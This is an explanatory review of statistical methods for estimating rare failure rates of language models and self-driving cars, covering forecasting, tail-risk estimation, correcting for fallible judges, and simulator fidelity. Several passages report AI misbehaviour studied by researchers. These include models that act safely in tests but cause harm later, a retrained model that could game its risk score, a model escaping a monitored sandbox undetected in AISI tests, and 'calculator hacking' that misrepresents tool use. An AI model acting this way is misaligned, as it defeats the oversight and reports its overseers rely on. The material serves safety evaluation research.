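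For several other measurements on WildChat, including the length and toxicity of replies, the forecasts were too high instead. Schwarzer and Niekum suspect that these scores flatten out near a maximum while the line keeps rising. In an earlier version of their paper, *Training ML Models with Predictable Failures*, they call over-prediction the "safety-favorable direction". In the later version, they warn that its size varies too much to serve as a reliable safety margin. An assessor who has only the test scores cannot tell whether the forecast will be too high or too low.

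### Training models whose failures are easier to forecast

If common prompts carry little information about rare ones, a better forecasting formula will not help. Schwarzer and Niekum therefore propose changing the model. During training, they repeatedly split a large set of prompts into a small "test" group and a large "deployment" group. They use the test group to forecast the highest risk scores in the deployment group, then adjust the model to reduce the forecast's squared error. Making the model riskier can also make the forecast more accurate, so they block adjustments aimed at raising any prompt's risk score.

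Their main experiment was a game in which Qwen3-0.6B had to keep a password secret. About 0.3% of the prompts were attacks optimised against the model, so a test group of 44 prompts usually contained none, while a deployment group of 891 usually contained some. On passwords not used in training, the new training reduced the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60. Ordinary safety training, which lowers the risk scores directly, reduced it by a factor of less than 6. Both kinds of training made the worst leak far less likely. In a simulated maze with rare traps, the new training reduced the error by a factor of 14, but training the agent just to perform better reduced it by a factor of 15.

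The safeguard is needed because, in an earlier trial without it, the squared forecast error fell from 2.9 to 0.33 but the highest probability of leaking the password rose from about 11% to over 50%.

The first attempts on the toxic WildChat prompts also went wrong. The forecasts became much more accurate, but the models stopped giving usable replies and produced mostly asterisks. The penalty meant to preserve normal behaviour had been applied at the wrong point in the response. Schwarzer and Niekum do not count those results as evidence for the method. They then developed a gentler version that limits how far the risk scores can move. It reduced the squared error on the toxic prompts by a factor of 3.2, and the models answered 79 of 80 ordinary prompts normally.

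This approach changes the system whose failure rate the assessor wants to know. The forecast applies only to the retrained model, so the developer has to release that model and repeat any other tests on it. The model may also learn to lower its risk score without becoming safer. In the password game, the score covered only the first token of the reply, so a model could have learned to leak the password later in the reply. Schwarzer and Niekum checked this with 8,064 longer replies from each version of a larger model, Qwen3-4B. The original model leaked the password in 388 replies, 170 of them after the first token, and the retrained model leaked it in none.

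The experiments did not test unknown kinds of failure, because each used new prompts of the same kinds that had appeared in training. A developer who already knows about a rare kind of prompt can test it directly and weight the result by how often such prompts occur in use. The training would be most valuable for kinds of prompt nobody has thought of, but there is no evidence yet that it makes failures on those prompts easier to forecast.

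### Estimating from internal activity

The extrapolation needs prompts with a measurable probability of failure. The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* argues for methods that work without finding a failing input. It focuses mainly on AI systems that behave well during testing in order to cause harm later. Such a system might almost never mistake a test for real use, so testers could search for a very long time without catching it. But its internal workings might still show that it would deliberately cause harm under some conditions.

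Suppose a catastrophe requires 20 internal features to be active at once, and each is active on 1 in 100 inputs. If the features are independent, the probability of a catastrophe is $(1/100)^{20} = 10^{-40}$. An event this rare would almost certainly never appear in a test, but ordinary inputs are enough to measure how often each feature is active. The Center's proposed method describes the inputs by a probability distribution and calculates approximately how each layer of the network transforms it. The distribution at the last layer then gives an estimate of the probability of failure.

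The Center considers this version fundamentally flawed. In one of its examples, a network computes a complicated yes-or-no function, computes it again in the next layer, and checks whether the two answers match. They always match, but the method loses track of how the first answer was computed and treats the two as independent coin flips, so it estimates a 50% chance of a match. Accurate estimates for arbitrary networks are probably also computationally infeasible. The Center hopes for estimates that are good enough to detect deliberate harm, and acknowledges that its methods had not yet outperformed importance sampling.

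In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) ran this comparison at the Center on models with one, two and four layers. They generated random inputs of eight types, such as strings of Python code or Spanish words. The rare event was that a particular token was the model's most probable next token. They first ran 4.3 billion inputs of each type through each model to find tokens for which this event had a probability between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. They then limited each estimation method to 65,536 runs of the model.

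The main activation method, Quadratic Logit Decomposition, splits the model's final internal activity on each sampled input into two uncorrelated parts. It then combines the first part from every input with the second part from every other input, turning 65,536 samples into as many as 4.3 billion artificial ones. The estimate is the share of these combinations that would produce the rare token.

For example, suppose the token appears only when both parts are unusually large, and each is large on 1 in 10,000 inputs. The sample would contain six or seven inputs where the first part is large and about as many where the second is, but probably none where both are. Recombining the parts gives an estimate of 1 in 100 million, which is correct if they are independent. But finding no joint cases in the sample only shows that the true rate is below about 5 in 100,000. If the two parts tend to be large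 together, the estimate could be thousands of times too low.

Both importance sampling methods that Wu and Hilton tried were more accurate on average than this method, which in turn did better than a simpler extrapolation from the model's output scores. The importance sampling methods search for inputs that produce the token, so they can fail where such inputs are too hard to find. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that computes SHA-256, a cryptographic function with a scrambled 256-bit output. Finding an input that gives a chosen output is infeasible, but treating the output as random easily gives its probability, about 1 in $2^{256}$. They did not find that avoiding the search had a comparable advantage in their trained language models. The experiments covered only single tokens from small models, with every input token drawn independently, which is a very different task from estimating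 whether an agent will carry out a harmful plan.

### Scoring estimates of very small probabilities

Comparing these methods requires a measure of error that works across many orders of magnitude. If the true probability is one in a billion, estimates of zero and two in a billion have the same squared error, although only the first says that the event cannot happen. Wu and Hilton used the Itakura–Saito loss, which depends on the ratio of the true probability $p$ to the estimate $\hat p$:

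$$L = \frac{p}{\hat p} - \ln\frac{p}{\hat p} - 1.$$

The loss is 6.7 for an estimate ten times too low and 1.4 for one ten times too high. It is a proper scoring rule, so forecasters who are unsure of the answer minimize their expected loss by reporting their honest expectation. But the loss is infinite for an estimate of zero, which importance sampling gives whenever its search finds nothing. Wu and Hilton therefore adjusted each method's estimates with a formula fitted to the known probabilities of other tokens.

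Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, object that nobody would have those known probabilities in practice. They propose a family of proper losses that need no such adjustment:

$$L = \int_{p}^{\hat p} \frac{t-p}{(t+\varepsilon)^{\alpha}}\,dt.$$

The small constant $\varepsilon$ keeps the loss finite when the estimate is zero, and $\alpha$ sets how much larger the loss is for underestimates than for overestimates. With $\alpha = 2$ and $\varepsilon = 0$, this is the Itakura–Saito loss. With $\alpha = 1.5$, an estimate ten times too low gives about the same loss as one ten times too high. To compare events of different rarity, they also multiply each loss by $p^{\alpha-2}$, so that it depends mainly on the relative error.

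They used these losses to test a new method that applies multilevel splitting to the model's internal activity instead of its inputs. The new method beat the strongest earlier method on the one-layer and four-layer models, and nearly tied with it on the two-layer model, when the penalties for high and low estimates were roughly equal. When the loss penalized underestimates much more heavily, Quadratic Logit Decomposition could do better, because it tends to overestimate. An assessor should therefore choose the penalty before comparing methods, based on how much worse a missed danger would be than a false alarm.

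Scoring an estimate with a proper loss still requires the true probability. An event with a probability of one in a billion would occur about four times in Wu and Hilton's 4.3 billion reference runs. A count of four gives a 95% interval from about a quarter of the observed rate to two and a half times that rate, so the reference value is rough. Much rarer events usually have no reference value to compare an estimate with.

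## Correcting for fallible judges and imperfect simulators

The accuracy of a failure count depends on how accurately each trial is judged. When failures are rare, a judge that is nearly always right can still make more mistakes than the system under test.

Suppose a chatbot gives a dangerous answer once in 10,000 responses, and a language model judges a million of its responses. The judge catches 90% of the dangerous answers and wrongly flags 1 in 1,000 of the safe ones.

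| Response | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Safe | 1,000 | 998,900 | 999,900 |
| All | 1,090 | 998,910 | 1,000,000 |

The judge flags 0.109% of responses, about 11 times the true failure rate of 0.01%, and only 8% of the flagged responses are real failures. The usual 95% interval, 0.103% to 0.116%, is narrow but far from the true rate. If the developers eliminated every dangerous answer, the judge would still flag 0.1% of responses.

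### Correcting for the judge's error rates

Let $s$ be the judge's sensitivity, the share of failures it flags, and let $f$ be its false-alarm rate, the share of successes it flags. (Its specificity is $1-f$.) If the true failure rate is $\theta$, the expected flag rate is

$$p = s\theta + f(1-\theta), \qquad\text{so}\qquad \theta = \frac{p-f}{s-f}.$$

In the example, this gives (0.00109 − 0.001)/(0.9 − 0.001), or 1 in 10,000. Epidemiologists call the formula the Rogan–Gladen estimator, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends it for language models used as judges. The denominator, called Youden's $J$, is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that flags successes as often as failures.

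Assessors estimate $s$ and $f$ from a calibration set, which people and the judge have both labelled. If the set holds $m_1$ failures and $m_0$ successes, and the judge has labelled $n$ other trials, the variance of the corrected rate is approximately

$$\frac{1}{(s-f)^2}\left[\frac{p(1-p)}{n} + \frac{(1-\theta)^2 f(1-f)}{m_0} + \frac{\theta^2 s(1-s)}{m_1}\right].$$

With a million judged responses, 10,000 labelled successes and 100 labelled failures, the standard error is 0.035 percentage points, or 3.5 times the failure rate. Nearly all of it comes from the middle term, the uncertainty about false alarms. If the judge flagged 12 of the 10,000 successes instead of 10, the corrected rate would be negative, and if it flagged 8, the corrected rate would be more than three times the true rate. Errors in sensitivity matter much less. An assessor who put it at 80% instead of 90% would overestimate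 the failure rate by only an eighth.

Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026) derive the same pattern for a related estimator in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*. An error in the false-alarm rate causes $(1-\theta)/\theta$ times as much bias as an equal error in the sensitivity, or about 10,000 times as much in this example. An overall accuracy figure, like the 92% OpenAI gave for the monitor it used on o1-preview, is therefore not enough for the correction.

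A small manual check is not enough to validate a judge when failures are rare. Broadwater used GPT-4o-mini to judge 72,620 responses and reviewed 100 of the verdicts by hand. Even if all 100 were right, the judge could still be wrong 3% of the time, which is more than twice the 1.3% rate of harmful responses measured for GPT-OSS-20B, one of the tested models.

*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* shows how to include this uncertainty in an interval. In that 2026 study, GPT-5.4 sorted 65,704 pairs of points from different scientific reviewers into similar and not similar. On a calibration set of 164 pairs, it correctly classified 61 of the 70 similar pairs and 91 of the 94 others. The researchers recalculated the corrected share 10,000 times, each time drawing new values for the sensitivity and specificity and resampling the papers under review, and took the middle 95% of the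 results as the interval. Three errors in 94 dissimilar pairs are compatible with a false-alarm rate from about 0.7% to 9%, so this calibration set would be far too small to measure something rare.

Assessors could instead ignore the judge and count the failures in the human-labelled sample. In the chatbot example, this would give the same precision with about a twelfth of the labels. Lee and colleagues worked out when the correction does better, assuming unlimited judged responses. If the judge is equally accurate on failures and successes, a 99% accurate judge helps only when the failure rate is between about 1% and 99%, and a judge below 85% accuracy never helps. They tried seven judges on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two responses, and none was accurate enough for the correction to beat human labels alone. On an easier benchmark, GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough.

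All these methods also treat the human labels as correct. If labelers wrongly marked even 1 in 10,000 safe answers as dangerous, the apparent failure rate would double.

### Checking the cases that the judge did not flag

Some teams have people check only the flagged cases. In the example, they would find 90 real failures and report a rate of 0.009%, which is close to the true rate because the judge catches most failures. If the judge caught only 20% of failures, they would report 0.002%. Teams cannot tell from the flagged cases alone what share of failures their judge catches, so this procedure gives only a lower limit on the number of failures in the sample.

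A two-stage design also looks for missed failures:

1. Run the judge on all the trials.
2. Have people check every flagged trial, or a random sample if there are too many.
3. Have people check a random sample of the unflagged trials.
4. Multiply the failure rate in each group by the group's share of all trials, and add the results.

This is stratified sampling, with the judge's verdict defining the strata. If people check all 1,090 flagged responses and 10,000 unflagged ones, the standard error is about 33% of the failure rate. Labelling the same number of randomly chosen responses would give a standard error of 95% of the failure rate.

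The estimate still depends heavily on whether the sample of 10,000 unflagged responses contains a missed failure. There is a 90% chance that it contains none, in which case the estimate is 0.009%. If it contains one, that failure represents about 100 among all the unflagged responses and raises the estimate to 0.019%. An upper bound is harder to lower, because finding no failures in the sample is still consistent with a rate of 0.03% among unflagged responses, three times the true overall rate.

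If the judge gives a score instead of a yes or no, people can check the more suspicious unflagged cases more often. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, give a general estimator that allows for this:

$$\hat\theta = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\mu_i + \frac{R_i}{\pi_i}(Y_i-\mu_i)\right].$$

Here $\mu_i$ is the predicted probability that trial $i$ failed, $R_i$ is 1 if a person checked the trial and 0 otherwise, $\pi_i$ is the probability of choosing it for a check, and $Y_i$ is the human label. Every trial must have a nonzero chance of selection, as with any sample drawn with unequal probabilities.

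### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference measures many trials cheaply and a random few accurately, then corrects the cheap average by the observed difference. If the judge has labelled $n$ trials, and people and the judge have both labelled $m$ others, the estimate is

$$\hat\theta = \bar{\hat Y}_n + (\bar Y_m - \bar{\hat Y}_m),$$

where $\hat Y$ is the judge's label, $Y$ is the human one, and the bars are averages over the $n$ or $m$ trials. Suppose a judge flags 22% of 100,000 responses. In a separate random sample of 500, people find 100 failures and the judge flags 108. The judge's rate was 1.6 percentage points too high in this sample, so the estimate is 22% − 1.6%, or 20.4%.

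The estimate is unbiased however bad the judge is, provided that the 500 responses come from the same distribution as the rest. It is more precise than the human labels alone if

$$\frac{\operatorname{Var}(\hat Y)}{n} + \frac{\operatorname{Var}(Y-\hat Y)}{m} < \frac{\operatorname{Var}(Y)}{m}.$$

When failures are rare and $n$ is very large, this roughly means that the judge must disagree with the people less often than the system fails. In the dangerous-answer example, they disagree on 1,010 responses in a million and the chatbot fails on 100, so the variance is about ten times higher than with human labels alone.

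A tuned version avoids this loss by giving the judge a weight $\lambda$:

$$\hat\theta_\lambda = \bar Y_m + \lambda\,(\bar{\hat Y}_n - \bar{\hat Y}_m).$$

Statisticians call the judge's label a control variate, meaning a cheap quantity with a well-known average that is correlated with the expensive one. With $\lambda = 0$, the estimate uses only the human labels, and with $\lambda = 1$ it is the formula above. The best weight is

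$$\lambda^* = \frac{n}{n+m}\cdot\frac{\operatorname{Cov}(Y,\hat Y)}{\operatorname{Var}(\hat Y)},$$

and it multiplies the variance of the human-only estimate by $1-\frac{n}{n+m}\rho^2$, where $\rho$ is the correlation between the human and judge labels. The table compares the variances for equal numbers of randomly chosen human labels and unlimited judge labels. Both judges catch 90% of failures.

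| Method | Failure rate 0.01%, false-alarm rate 0.1% | Failure rate 20%, false-alarm rate 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone | 1 | 1 |
| Sensitivity and specificity correction | 12.5 | 0.48 |
| Prediction-powered inference, $\lambda = 1$ | 10.1 | 0.37 |
| Prediction-powered inference, best $\lambda$ | 0.93 | 0.33 |

At a failure rate of 20%, one human label used with the judge gives as much information as about three without it. At 0.01%, even the best weight reduces the variance by only 7%. With the same judge, the two-stage design reduced it by almost 90%, because it used the judge's flags to choose which responses people labeled.

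### Results with language models as judges

Chen and colleagues tested these methods on human votes comparing Claude Opus 4 with three other models, using GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 as judges. They used a tenth of each dataset, about 41 to 49 votes, for calibration, and repeated the analysis with 1,000 random splits. In three of the six combinations of judge and opponent, intervals from the uncorrected judge never contained the true win rate. The tuned method's 90% intervals had about the right coverage and were 27 to 30 percentage points wide, compared with 35 to 44 for the untuned method and 76 to 96 for the sensitivity and specificity correction. But 41 to 49 human votes alone would give narrower intervals, about 24 to 26 points wide by the normal approximation. The judges were too weak to add much, with $J$ between 0.14 and 0.46.

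Shen and colleagues got modest gains by estimating the failure rate and the judge's error rates together and restricting the error rates to ranges that were plausible given the human labels. In tests on toxic comments and unsafe chatbot responses, this reduced the squared error by up to about 9%. When they also grouped the cases by the judge's confidence, the reduction was up to about 30%, with the largest gains when there were few human labels. The restriction introduces some bias, which persists as the sample grows if the ranges are wrong.

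The sensitivity and specificity correction is less precise, but Lee and colleagues show that it still works when the calibration set and the test data contain different shares of failures, as long as the judge's two error rates are the same in both. An assessor can therefore add known failures to a calibration set that would otherwise contain very few. Adding them would bias prediction-powered inference, because the average difference between the human and judge labels depends on the share of failures.

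The judge's error rates may differ between systems. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) compares Gemma 3 12B with Qwen 2.5 7B on biology questions, where Gemma's true accuracy was 4.8 percentage points higher. With Mistral Large as the judge and one set of error rates for both models, the corrected estimate put Gemma 33 points behind, with a 95% interval of 19 to 49 points. The judge's $J$ was 0.38 on Qwen's answers but only 0.09 on Gemma's. Tuned prediction-powered inference, with separate human labels for each model, put Gemma ahead by 14.9 points, but its interval of 5.9 to 23.7 points still excluded the true difference.

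Fiedler advises assessors to report $J$ for each model with a confidence interval and to make weaker claims when $J$ is low. Assessors should also choose at random which cases to label. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) notes that most methods of this kind assume the choice of cases does not depend on earlier results, although recent extensions relax this assumption.

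### Failure records that leave out the type of failure

Correct labels can still be too coarse. A self-driving car's safety monitor can fail by braking needlessly or by missing a danger, but its log may show only that it failed. In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) studied how the log's level of detail, which they call "fidelity", affects a reliability claim. They used conservative Bayesian inference, which starts from a few beliefs that the assessor can justify, instead of a complete prior distribution, and reports the lowest confidence consistent with those beliefs.

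In the paper's example, the assessor starts out 90% confident that the monitor makes at most about one error in 10 billion decisions, and needs to be 95% confident that its error rate is below a chosen limit. If the monitor never fails, it makes no difference that the log omits the type of failure. If it fails once after about 900 billion correct decisions, an assessor who knows the type of failure needs about 10 trillion more correct decisions to regain 95% confidence, roughly a thousand times as many as an assessor who doesn't know it. The less detailed log therefore makes the claim too optimistic, even though the method is meant to give cautious estimates.

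With weaker starting beliefs, no number of correct decisions is enough. Those beliefs allow that a good monitor may never make one of the two types of error, so a single error of that type is strong evidence that the monitor is bad. If the type is unknown, Salako and Muhammad recommend calculating the confidence for every possible split of the errors between the two types and reporting the lowest.

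These sampling methods treat the labels as correct, which is a strong assumption for this kind of system. When a monitor brakes, nobody sees what would have happened otherwise, so assessors have to simulate it. The label then depends on the accuracy of the simulator.

### What a simulated failure rate says about the road

Running a car's software in a simulator gives the failure rate in simulation, $\theta^s$, which may differ from the rate on the road, $\theta^r$. Zhao and colleagues split the difference between the two estimates into three parts:

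$$\hat\theta^s-\hat\theta^r = (\hat\theta^s-\theta^s) + (\theta^s-\theta^r) + (\theta^r-\hat\theta^r).$$

More simulated trials reduce the sampling error in $\hat\theta^s$, and more road trials reduce the sampling error in $\hat\theta^r$. The middle term is the simulator's bias, which only a better simulator can reduce.

Their measure, risk estimation fidelity, requires the two estimates to lie within a tolerance $\varepsilon$ of each other with probability above $1-\alpha$. In their example, the tolerance is 2 percentage points and the required probability is 95%. The car has 17 near misses in 500 road scenarios (3.4%) and 45 in 2,000 simulated ones (2.25%). The estimates differ by 1.15 points with a standard error of 0.88, so the probability that they are within tolerance is 83% and the simulator fails. With 4,000 simulated scenarios and 102 near misses, the probability rises to 91%, which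 is still too low. After the engineers improve the simulator, the car has 58 near misses in 2,000 simulated scenarios and the simulator passes.

They then run 50,000 scenarios in the improved simulator and get a near-miss rate of 2.83%, with a 95% interval of 2.7% to 3.0%. This interval applies only to the simulator. Widening it by the 2-point tolerance to cover the road gives about 0.7% to 5.0%, which is no more informative than the 1.8% to 5.0% from the 500 road scenarios.

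Passing the test is also weak evidence when failures are rare. If a car crashes in 1 in 1,000 road scenarios, a sample of 500 will probably contain no crashes. A simulator in which the car can never crash would then match the road data perfectly. Zhao and colleagues therefore treat a failed comparison as a useful warning, but want a pass to come with evidence that the simulator's physical models are sound. They also note that the simulated and real failure rates can agree even if the failures are very different.

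### Combining simulated and road tests

Zhao and colleagues leave combining simulated and road evidence to future work, but the control variate formula applies directly if testers can reproduce each road scenario in the simulator. In the formula, the simulated outcome replaces the judge's label and the road outcome replaces the human label.

Suppose the simulated copies of the 500 road scenarios contain 13 near misses, 10 of them in scenarios that also had one on the road. In another 50,000 simulated scenarios from the same operational profile, the rate is 2.83%. The best weight is about 0.75, so the estimated road rate is

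$$3.4\% + 0.75\times(2.83\% - 2.6\%) = 3.6\%.$$

The standard error falls from 0.81 to 0.61 percentage points, as it would if the testers had driven about 885 road scenarios instead of 500. If none of the 13 simulated near misses had matched a real one, the simulations would have barely reduced the standard error, even with the same overall rates. Comparing outcomes scenario by scenario is therefore a stricter test of a simulator than comparing its failure rate with the failure rate on the road.

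The method works poorly when the paired scenarios contain no failures. All 500 differences are then zero, so with $\lambda = 1$ the formula returns the simulated rate, and the usual interval includes no uncertainty about the simulator's bias. But by the rule of three, up to 0.6% of scenarios could fail on the road and not in the simulator.

### When the simulator lacks a cause of failure

Suppose glare from a low sun blinds a car's camera and causes a crash in 100 of every million scenarios, but the simulator does not model glare. All other causes together produce one crash per million scenarios, and the simulator reproduces them perfectly. The simulated crash rate will be about 100 times too low, however many scenarios the testers run. Importance sampling and splitting cannot help, because glare never causes a crash in the simulator.

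Only tests outside the simulator can reveal crashes from causes it leaves out, such as glare. If glare causes a crash in 1 in 10,000 road scenarios, a test of 500 scenarios has a 95% chance of containing no glare crash. It takes about 30,000 road scenarios without a crash from a missing cause to show with 95% confidence that such causes add at most 1 in 10,000 to the crash rate. Zhao and colleagues call missed hazards catastrophic but say that simulated failures that never happen on the road may be tolerable. Their fidelity measure currently penalises both kinds of error equally, and they suggest changing it to reflect the difference.

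## Whether the sampling can be independent of the system under test

A test sample can depend on the system under test in three ways. Testers may use the system's behaviour to choose which cases to run. The system's actions may determine which situations it meets. And a language model may recognise a test and act differently than it would in ordinary use. Testers know how they chose their cases, so they can correct for that choice exactly. They have no such correction when the test situations differ from those this system would meet in use, or when the system behaves differently for users than it did in the test.

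### Fixed samples and tuned samples

Testers who draw 100,000 scenarios at random from the operational profile can run them on any version of a car without knowing how it fails, but they can need many more trials when failures are rare. In *Diffusion Models for Safety Validation of Autonomous Driving Systems*, Wang, Schlichting and colleagues (2025) simulated a car crossing a four-way junction while one other car approached. When the other car came from the south, 707 million random runs produced 1,028 collisions, or 1.45 in a million. When it came from the north, 2.5 million runs produced 1,892. The runs for all four directions took three weeks on a computer cluster.

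The researchers then trained a program to generate sensor errors that would make this car crash. Training for the southern approach took about 16 hours on one graphics card. The program is efficient because it has learned the weaknesses of one fixed driving policy. If developers change the policy, they must retrain the program or accept that it may miss the new policy's failures.

A test set can also be fixed in advance without being a random sample. Official safety ratings use standard manoeuvres, such as braking behind a slowing car, at a range of speeds. Parashar and Fan (2026), in *Scenario Generation for Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems Using Real-World Failure Records*, note that these standard tests give a baseline for comparing vehicles but do not expose the weaknesses of a particular one. They instead built 20 scenarios from American crash reports on automated vehicles. They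 kept 235 of 2,295 reports after removing those with redacted descriptions or movements that were hard to simulate, and 91% of the remaining reports described crashes at intersections. Since nobody knows how likely each scenario was to enter the set, the share of the 20 that a car fails is not an estimate of its failure rate.

Testers who select cases from a recorded pool face a similar choice. Most of the signals that Guerriero and colleagues compared, such as the system's confidence or the activity of its neurons, come from the system itself, so testers have to repeat the selection for each version. The exception is the error a separate network makes when reproducing the inputs. This error does not depend on the version under test, so the same sample can be used for every version, although the error may predict some versions' failures better than others'.

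### When a tuned sample is unbiased

Importance sampling is unbiased for any proposal distribution that covers all the possible failures. This remains true if testers built the proposal by studying the system's failures, provided that they then draw a fresh batch for the estimate. Once the search is over, the proposal is a fixed distribution with known probabilities, so

$$\mathbb{E}[\hat\theta \mid \text{search}] = \theta$$

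whatever the search found. Averaging over all possible searches also gives $\theta$.

The estimate usually cannot include cases found by a search for failures. The search moved towards them because they failed or nearly failed, and nobody can calculate how likely it was to reach each one. DeepEST and active testing can include every case they select because they calculate its selection probability before anyone labels it.

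Choosing among finished estimates also causes bias. If a team tries ten proposals, each giving an unbiased estimate with a standard error of 30% of the true rate, and reports the lowest result, the reported rate will be about 46% too low on average. This is because the lowest of ten independent, normally distributed estimates is on average 1.54 standard errors below the true value. The team may use the ten results to choose a proposal, but it must then draw new cases from that proposal and report an estimate based only on those.

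An unbiased estimate can still be very imprecise if the proposal was tuned to a different system. Defensive mixing limits this imprecision by drawing some of the trials from the operational profile. If half the trials come from that profile, no weight exceeds 2, so for rare failures the test needs at most about twice as many trials as direct sampling to be equally precise. In the worst case, the tuned half never produces a failure, and the testers effectively have a direct sample of half the size.

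The simulated car from the earlier example crashes in 5% of close cut-ins, which make up 0.1% of operation. Half of the proposal's scenarios come from close cut-ins and half from the profile. In the later versions below, some or all of the crashes happen at roundabouts instead, but the overall rate stays at 5 in 100,000. The last two columns give the number of trials needed for a standard error of 10% of the rate.

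| Share of crashes in close cut-ins | Share at roundabouts | Tuned mixture | Direct sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 3,900 | 2 million |
| 99% | 1% | 44,000 | 2 million |
| 50% | 50% | 2 million | 2 million |
| 0% | 100% | 4 million | 2 million |

If 1% of the crashes move to roundabouts, the test needs 11 times as many trials, and if half of them move, the whole advantage is lost. The testers may not notice, because even with half the crashes at roundabouts, 95% of tests with 3,900 trials would contain no roundabout crash.

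### Learning from the failures of other systems

Some designs use the failures of other systems to decide where to test. *Testing Scenario Library Generation for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (Shuo Feng and colleagues, 2020) builds libraries of driving scenarios with a surrogate driver, a simple model of how a car reacts to traffic. Each scenario's score is its frequency on the road multiplied by the probability that the surrogate driver gets into trouble in it. The highest-scoring scenarios form the library. Testers draw most tests from the library and a small share from the remaining scenarios, then weight the results. Because the library does not depend on the car under test, they can build it once and use it for many cars.

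Feng and colleagues later applied the idea to the surrounding traffic in *Dense Reinforcement Learning for Safety Validation of Autonomous Vehicles* (2023). The other vehicles drive normally most of the time but make dangerous moves, with known probabilities, at moments that a reinforcement learning program learned to select. This made the evaluation 1,000 to 100,000 times as fast. The experiments included a real automated car on test tracks, with simulated vehicles around it.

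Such gains depend on how closely the tested car resembles the surrogate. The table above applies here if we read "close cut-ins" as the situations in which the surrogate driver crashes. Jingxuan Yang and colleagues, in *Adaptive Safety Evaluation for Connected and Automated Vehicles with Sparse Control Variates* (2022), acknowledge that a large mismatch can severely reduce efficiency. They leave the test scenarios unchanged and adjust the results afterwards with control variates fitted to track the tested car's results as closely as possible.

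*Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2018) uses the failures of earlier, weaker versions of an agent to predict where the finished agent is likely to fail. If the finished agent fails once in 100,000 episodes, running that many gives about one failure, which is too few to learn from. An early version that failed once in 100 episodes would have produced about 1,000, and the developers may already have them on record from training. The method trains a network to predict the failure probability $f(x)$ from an episode's starting conditions, then draws starting conditions in proportion to $Op(x)\sqrt{f(x)}$, the square-root rule described earlier. In simulated driving and simulated humanoid control, it estimated failure rates in minutes to hours instead of days. Direct sampling was sometimes inadequate even with as much computation as training the agent had taken.

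The square root also reduces the effect of the predictor's errors. If $f(x)$ is 100 times too low for some situation, a failure there gets about 10 times the weight it should, rather than 100. But the predictor has no data on situations the early agents never reached. For example, if a car always crashes at the first junction, there is no data on how it would drive on the motorway.

### Situations that the system brings about

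A car that brakes late will find itself closer to the vehicle ahead, and a coding agent that deletes a file will later have to work without it. We can write the probability of a whole run as

$$p(\text{run}) = p(x_0)\prod_t \pi(a_t\mid h_t)\,E(s_{t+1}\mid h_t,a_t).$$

Here $x_0$ is the starting situation, $h_t$ is everything that has happened up to step $t$, $\pi$ is the system's rule for choosing its action $a_t$, and $E$ is the rule for how the rest of the world responds. Testers can draw $x_0$ independently of the system and choose $E$ in advance, but they cannot draw the later situations in advance because those depend partly on the system's actions.

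A system's behavior affects which situations it encounters, so situations recorded from one system are not a sample of those another will encounter. Suppose a car follows closely, so other drivers cut in just ahead of it in 0.1% of scenarios. It crashes in 5% of these cut-ins, which gives a crash rate of 5 in 100,000. A new car leaves longer gaps, so drivers cut in three times as often, but it crashes in 2% of cut-ins. Its crash rate is 0.3% × 2%, or 6 in 100,000. Testers who ran the new car on the old car's recorded situations would calculate 0.1% × 2%, or 2 in 100,000. They would conclude that the new car was much safer than the old one, when it is slightly more dangerous.

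Another defect of replaying a recording is that the recorded vehicles don't react to the new car. If the new car brakes earlier than the old one did, the recorded vehicle behind may hit it, although a real driver would have slowed down. Testers could in principle reweight the old car's runs by the product of the ratios $\pi_{\text{new}}/\pi_{\text{old}}$ over all steps. But as in other long simulations, these products can become extreme, and the old runs contain no information about actions that the old car never took.

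Testers can still sample many things independently of the system. For a car, these include the starting positions and speeds, the destinations, the weather and the rules that govern the other drivers. In the junction study, the researchers randomly drew the cars' positions, speeds and routes, the sensor errors, and a parameter of the other car's driving style, and then let each run unfold. A different driving policy could start from the same draws and end up in different encounters. For a software agent, testers could draw the task, the initial files and the rules by which tools and users respond.

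The length of the runs also matters, because an agent can reach some situations only after many steps. After incidents with a long-running model, OpenAI concluded that an evaluation is most useful when it reflects the distribution and length of real runs. It built adversarial tests from observed failures and found that improving on these tests led to safer behaviour in production. As with the scenarios from crash reports, the share of these tests that a model fails does not estimate how often it fails in real use.

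A system can determine which trials enter the calculation by refusing some of them. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested whether models could escape a simulated sandbox, an environment meant to confine them, while a monitor watched their actions. 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news article, reports that 45% of Claude Mythos 5.2's attempts in the weakest sandbox succeeded without raising an alarm. That figure excludes the 64% of runs in which the model refused to try, so undetected escapes occurred in about 16% of all runs. The 16% figure estimates how often this test ends in an undetected escape, but the 45% figure is the one needed to judge how well the monitor works.

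### Conversations begun by an older model

OpenAI's deployment simulation faces the same difficulty, because the candidate model continues conversations that an older model began. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* measures the effect of the older conversations by having GPT-5.4 reply to conversations from GPT-5.2's deployment and to conversations from its own, and comparing the resulting rates. It also compares the simulated rates on GPT-5.4's own conversations with the rates in real use, which shows the error due to the simulated environment.

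The environment caused the largest errors. The worst forecast was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its browser tool as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched the web. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 turns, and the real rate was 35.2. With a perfect environment, the largest error in any of the 20 categories would have been a factor of about 2.5. The researchers suspect the main cause was a technical difference, since corrected, between their sampling software and the production software. The older model's replies had a modest effect, but GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 are closely related, and the candidate wrote only one reply.

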